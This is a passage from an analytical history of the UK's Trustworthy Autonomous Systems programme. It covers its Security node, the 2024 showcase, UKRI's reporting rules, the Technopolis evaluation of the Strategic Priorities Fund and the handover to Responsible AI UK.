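The node also had plenty of industrial contacts of its own. About 50 people from 30 organisations attended its first stakeholder workshop in March 2021, and its seminar speakers that year came from firms including Airbus, BAE Systems and Thales. BAE and Thales were also hub partners, so they had at least two ways into the programme. UKRI had wanted a single point of contact, but having more than one was probably good for the companies. A firm with a specific security problem would rather talk to a security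 researcher, while one that didn't know whom to ask could start with the hub.

The pandemic was the main difficulty the node reported. Its junior researchers from Lancaster and Cranfield did not meet one another in person until November 2021, a year after the node started. Contact with other nodes must have been harder still, since these researchers shared a grant. The TAS-S blog described a researchers' workshop that went ahead in February 2023 at the third attempt, after rail strikes and illness had stopped the first two. That spring the node held its first large face-to-face event for stakeholders.

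Other nodes had similar trouble. In *TAS community gathers for our first International Symposium*, the University of Bristol blamed the pandemic for keeping the hub and nodes from gathering the community until a three-day conference at Heriot-Watt in July 2023. This account leaves out the All Hands Meetings of 2021 and 2022, the second of which had posters and demonstrations. But if Bristol's researchers felt they had not properly met the rest of the programme until its third year, those meetings had not done enough to bring people together. The symposium relied on the nodes, with the Trust node's university hosting it and the Security node supplying a papers chair.

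The Security node reported no friction with the hub, but this is weak evidence that there was none, since its reports acknowledged EPSRC's support and few researchers would complain about the hub in such a document. The reports are more useful as a record of activity. They list joint events in every period, including a workshop where the nodes compared their work on equality and responsible innovation.

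Corinne May-Chahal replaced Suri as the node's leader in April 2024 and stayed until October. Cranfield gives 30 April as the end of the grant, so the node seems to have had an extension, and it outlasted the hub by about two months.

### The showcase of March 2024

On 5 and 6 March 2024 the hub brought the programme together for a showcase at the Institution of Engineering and Technology in London. It organised the sessions by area of application rather than by research node, under six themes: culture, defence, energy and the environment, regulation, health, and transport. Finance and household devices, which had been key sectors in 2021, did not have their own sessions.

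This arrangement brought together people who held different grants. In one health session, speakers from York, Edinburgh and Southampton discussed who is responsible when medical AI goes wrong. Moffat from the Security node sat on the transport panel with Kerstin Eder of Bristol, who co-wrote the specification paper, and a speaker from the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales. Banks, from the sector committee of 2021, chaired the defence panel, which included Weisi Guo of the Security node and speakers from Thales and BAE Systems.

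The exhibition had 26 booths, on subjects including forest pests, cancer care, robot wheelchairs and the Kaspar robot. Only one booth's description named a node. This was an improvement for visitors from hospitals or transport firms, because the division into "functionality" and "verifiability" meant little outside the programme. It may have been less satisfying for the nodes, which had done much of the work. Only two of their six original leaders, Calinescu and Ramamoorthy, were listed as speakers.

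In the evening a jazz musician played with three AI performers, and an AI folk musician responded to a human one. Ramchurn had invited visitors to point out gaps in the research and collaborate on new opportunities. By then the Security node's grant had eight weeks left on its original schedule, so anyone who found a new partner at the showcase would probably need new funding to work with them.

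## Checking the results: reporting, evaluation and the handover to Responsible AI UK

UKRI could check on the TAS programme by demanding regular reports while the grants were running and by paying outsiders to judge the results. The reporting rules for the responsibility projects are public and quite detailed, but the main outside evaluation covers 33 other programmes as well as TAS and contains little about the hub.

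### Reports, spending and deadlines

UKRI required each responsibility project to report on its progress twice a year, using non-financial measures from the programme's business case. The funding call doesn't list these measures, so they may have covered collaboration with the hub or just counted papers and events.

UKRI planned to monitor spending more closely. It would agree a spending plan with each project at the start, and the project would then have to report immediately any difference of more than 5% from a year's planned spending. A grant of £400,000 to £700,000, spent evenly over 30 months, comes to £160,000 to £280,000 a year. The reporting threshold was therefore £8,000 to £14,000, which a project could exceed if one researcher started a few months late.

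A project could ask to change its plan, but UKRI's answer would depend on spending across all the associated grants, so it might refuse one project's request because of delays in another. UKRI also ruled out extensions, except in exceptional circumstances under the Equality Act, and left universities to pay for any overrun. It planned interviews for September 2021 and a firm start on 1 January 2022, which gave the winners less than four months to recruit.

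EPSRC's power to cut or end a grant after a bad review was strong but awkward to use, because ending a 30-month grant early would waste much of what EPSRC had already spent. The spending reports were probably more useful from day to day.

These rules suited the funder's budget better than the research. Leaders of other SPF programmes told Technopolis that grants may need to last several months longer when people from different disciplines have to learn to work together. UKRI required the responsibility projects to have interdisciplinary teams but did not let them finish late.

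### What is known about the hub's own terms

The published conditions applied only to the responsibility projects. A search for the hub's own conditions found no public copy. UKRI may not have been equally strict with the whole programme, since the Security node seems to have had an extension. Either the nodes had looser terms or UKRI made exceptions, perhaps because of the pandemic.

EPSRC's (2022) terms for another programme, its manufacturing research hubs, give an idea of what the council could ask of a hub. They required advance approval of the management structure, including the director and senior investigators, and of any later changes to it. Each hub had to send EPSRC's project officer the minutes of every management committee, and the council could attend any meeting. Each hub also had to employ a manager and someone to lead on equality and diversity.

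The TAS Hub had staff in similar roles, but that doesn't show that it had similar terms. If it did, EPSRC would have approved changes to the Hub's senior leadership and known much more about the Hub's internal disagreements than outsiders can.

### Fixed dates and the hub's own grants

Fixed dates are harder to manage for a hub that gives out grants, because its spending depends on other universities. The hub's £11.7 million grant averaged about £2.9 million a year, so if it had the same 5% rule as the responsibility projects, it would have had to report any difference above roughly £146,000. Two pump-priming projects of £100,000 each slipping into the next financial year would have exceeded that threshold.

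Even without such a rule, the end date limited what the hub could fund. A 12-month project had to start by 1 September 2023 to finish before the hub's grant ended. The pump-priming call of August 2021 allowed about seven months before projects started. At that pace, the last call for year-long projects had to open by about February 2023, 18 months before the hub closed. After that, the hub could fund shorter projects or run a faster competition, but it couldn't run another ordinary round to address a new problem.

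Short grants with fixed start dates were a sensible way to limit this risk, but they favour teams that already employ the right people and leave little time for work that depends on outside organisations. In one TAS-funded project, DAISY, the universities of York and Southampton worked with a hospital trust to develop a robot that could help assess emergency patients. A project like that can easily lose months to ethical approval and hospital schedules.

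The hub's end date also made it harder to find out what its grants had achieved. Technopolis expected the outcomes of SPF programmes to appear two to three years after a programme finished. For the hub, that means between August 2026 and August 2027, when it has no grant to pay anyone to look for them.

### The evaluation of the Strategic Priorities Fund

UKRI hired Technopolis, with partners Science-Metrix, Ipsos MORI and CECAN, to evaluate the fund. They worked in four phases from 2020 to 2025, and the final report came out in April 2026. The evaluators were independent of the hub, though UKRI paid them to assess its own fund.

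The evaluators began with a "theory of change", an account of how the fund's activities should lead to results, and then looked for evidence of each step. They used surveys, interviews, grant records, publication data and the outputs researchers had reported to UKRI. The fund had 34 programmes and just over 1,000 projects. The final phase of the evaluation drew on more than 280 people, an average of about eight per programme.

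Of the final interviews, 51 were for case studies of eight programmes, and TAS was not one of them. Technopolis chose the eight to cover a range of subjects, partners and funding rounds, so TAS's absence doesn't imply that it had done badly. But it does mean that nobody examined TAS in the same depth as the eight, which Technopolis followed over several years.

The evaluators had hoped to fill such gaps with evaluations of the individual programmes. They expected at least 12 final evaluations but had only five by the end of April 2025. A search found no separate evaluation of TAS. This is a little surprising, because UKRI expected the larger programmes to carry out some form of evaluation, and TAS had the ninth largest budget of the 34. UKRI had also promised a monitoring and evaluation plan for TAS, and the responsibility projects had to supply information for it, so UKRI probably holds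 more evidence about the programme than it has published.

Another study may provide some of that evidence. UKRI (2025) announced a £499,060 contract with the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate EPSRC's investments in AI between 2013 and 2029. The notice doesn't name TAS, but EPSRC managed the programme, which ran within those dates. UKRI scheduled an evaluation of investments up to 2024 for 2024/5, but a search found no published report. The last phase is due in 2029/30, at least four and a half years after the hub closed.

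Technopolis was positive about the fund as a whole. For every £1 million spent, researchers with SPF grants reported 1.78 influences on policy and practice, compared with 0.64 for other UKRI grants from the same years. Technopolis also judged the fund good value for money, but only four programmes had tried to put a monetary value on their benefits, and TAS was not one of them.

These averages are a poor guide to any one programme. In computing, for example, 48% of SPF applications also covered another field, compared with 60% of UKRI's other computing applications. The SPF figure covers several programmes besides TAS, but it is a good reason not to assume TAS shared every strength of the fund.

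The evaluation also provides little evidence on whether hubs are worth their cost. Technopolis found that 83% of programmes held workshops or similar events to connect their projects, so the TAS Hub's meetings were not unusual. The leaders of the UK Climate Resilience programme told Technopolis that their "gluing" roles, which connected projects and combined their findings, had been essential. That supports paying for coordination in general. But Technopolis did not study the costs of coordination, so it could not tell UKRI whether a cheaper arrangement would have worked as well as an £11.7 million hub.

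### A score of 3.3

The evaluation's most precise figure for TAS is for one project, Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, which scored 3.3 on the Multidisciplinarity Index, where the world average is 1.

The index measures the range of disciplines in a research team. Science-Metrix took the researchers named on each grant and looked up their earlier papers in Scopus, a large database of academic publications. A team whose members had published in fields that rarely appear together would score high. Science-Metrix then adjusted the score for what is normal in the project's subject. The team scored 3.3 times the average for comparable work.

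The adjustment makes scores harder to compare between subjects. Several quantum physics projects came near the top of the list, probably because mixed teams are rare in their field and even a moderately mixed one stands out. The TAS score is also based on only five researchers and comes from a table of the highest scorers, so it is not evidence of how a typical TAS project would score.

Most importantly, the index describes what the five researchers had published before the project, so it doesn't measure the hub. UKRI chose the team through a call that required several disciplines, and the hub neither assembled the team nor awarded its grant. The score is good evidence that UKRI's call attracted at least one very mixed group, but it can't show whether the researchers worked well together or whether the hub helped them.

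A fairer test of the hub would compare how often researchers from different nodes published together before and after they joined the programme. The joint paper on specifications would count in the hub's favour, but one paper can't show a trend.

### The hub's claims and the outside evidence

Middleton's March 2021 slides for the hub called the programme the "world's largest research programme" on trustworthy AI and autonomous systems. The figures in the slides described the programme's size rather than its results, but it was still too early for many results.

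Later praise often came from people with a stake in the hub. Ramchurn, for example, spoke of its help for younger academics. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper from RAi UK, which he now leads, cites the hub as proof that working with experts in a field produces more trustworthy and usable AI, but gives no measurements to support this.

The best outside evidence comes from interviews with government representatives, who told Technopolis that the Department for Transport used information from the hub in developing its 2025 *Transport AI Action Plan*, which sets out how the department will work with AI. UKRI had this kind of use in mind when it asked for a single point of contact.

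This is still modest evidence, because Technopolis doesn't say what the information was or whether the plan would have looked different without it. The department was also one of the programme's original government partners, according to Technopolis' technical annex, so it was easier to reach than a department with no connection to TAS. Even so, the hub got its work to officials who had a use for it, which many research programmes fail to do.

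### What passed to Responsible AI UK

Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) is the £31 million UKRI programme that Ramchurn has led as chief executive since 2023. It covers AI in general, including the large language models behind chatbots, so its scope is broader than the hub's.

RAi UK probably grew out of a call on responsible and trustworthy AI, for which EPSRC (2022) published an equality assessment that November. EPSRC and the US National Science Foundation had sponsored a preparatory workshop in May 2022. If this was RAi UK's call, planning for RAi UK began before the hub was halfway through its grant. Any eligible UK team could apply, so the hub's leaders were not guaranteed the funding.

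The overlap was useful. People who ran Clean Air, another SPF programme, told Technopolis they should have planned earlier for what came afterwards, and according to the evaluation, Clean Air's networks could break up without a successor. TAS had a related programme in place, under the same leader, for at least eight months before the hub closed.

It is unclear how many of the hub's other leaders and staff moved with him. The hub's partnership with Good Systems, a research programme at the University of Texas at Austin, did continue, and Technopolis reports that the hub and Good Systems both became part of the wider RAi UK network. This was one of the clearer benefits of continuity, because an overseas partner has little reason to stay in touch with a hub that has closed.

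Some of RAi UK's activities also resemble the TAS Hub's. In its annual report, RAi UK (2025) describes enterprise fellowships, a hackathon and a training bootcamp. The fellows' projects include early prediction of dementia and a system to support decisions in banana processing. The TAS Hub had offered fellowships and planned business incubators, so RAi UK may have built on that experience, but many research programmes do similar things.

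The 2025 paper is the most direct attempt to pass on lessons from TAS. RAi UK wrote it with the European Trustworthy AI Association after a workshop in London on 8 April 2025, and drew on several programmes, including TAS and Confiance.AI, a French programme on AI for industry. Three of its points bear on how to run a hub:

- collaboration between disciplines needs deliberate organisation, because many experts have little appetite for leaving their own field;
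- research grants should reward work that combines disciplines;
- methods that succeed in a hub are hard to move into ordinary industrial practice.

Most of these lessons are pooled, so it is hard to tell which came from TAS. The first fits the hub's experience with its Syllabus Lab, where most of the experts left before the joint work on courses began. The last is a useful admission from an organisation with good reason to praise the hub. The paper also raises the question of how to create a "sustained, international equivalent" of the TAS Hub, which suggests that its authors saw the hub's four-year term and single-country scope as limitations.

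RAi UK was still active in November 2025, when it planned to publish more papers on healthcare and education in December. In April 2026 Technopolis described it in the present tense as a UK-wide network, but it based that passage on interviews from 2025. RAi UK's status at the end of 2026 is less certain.
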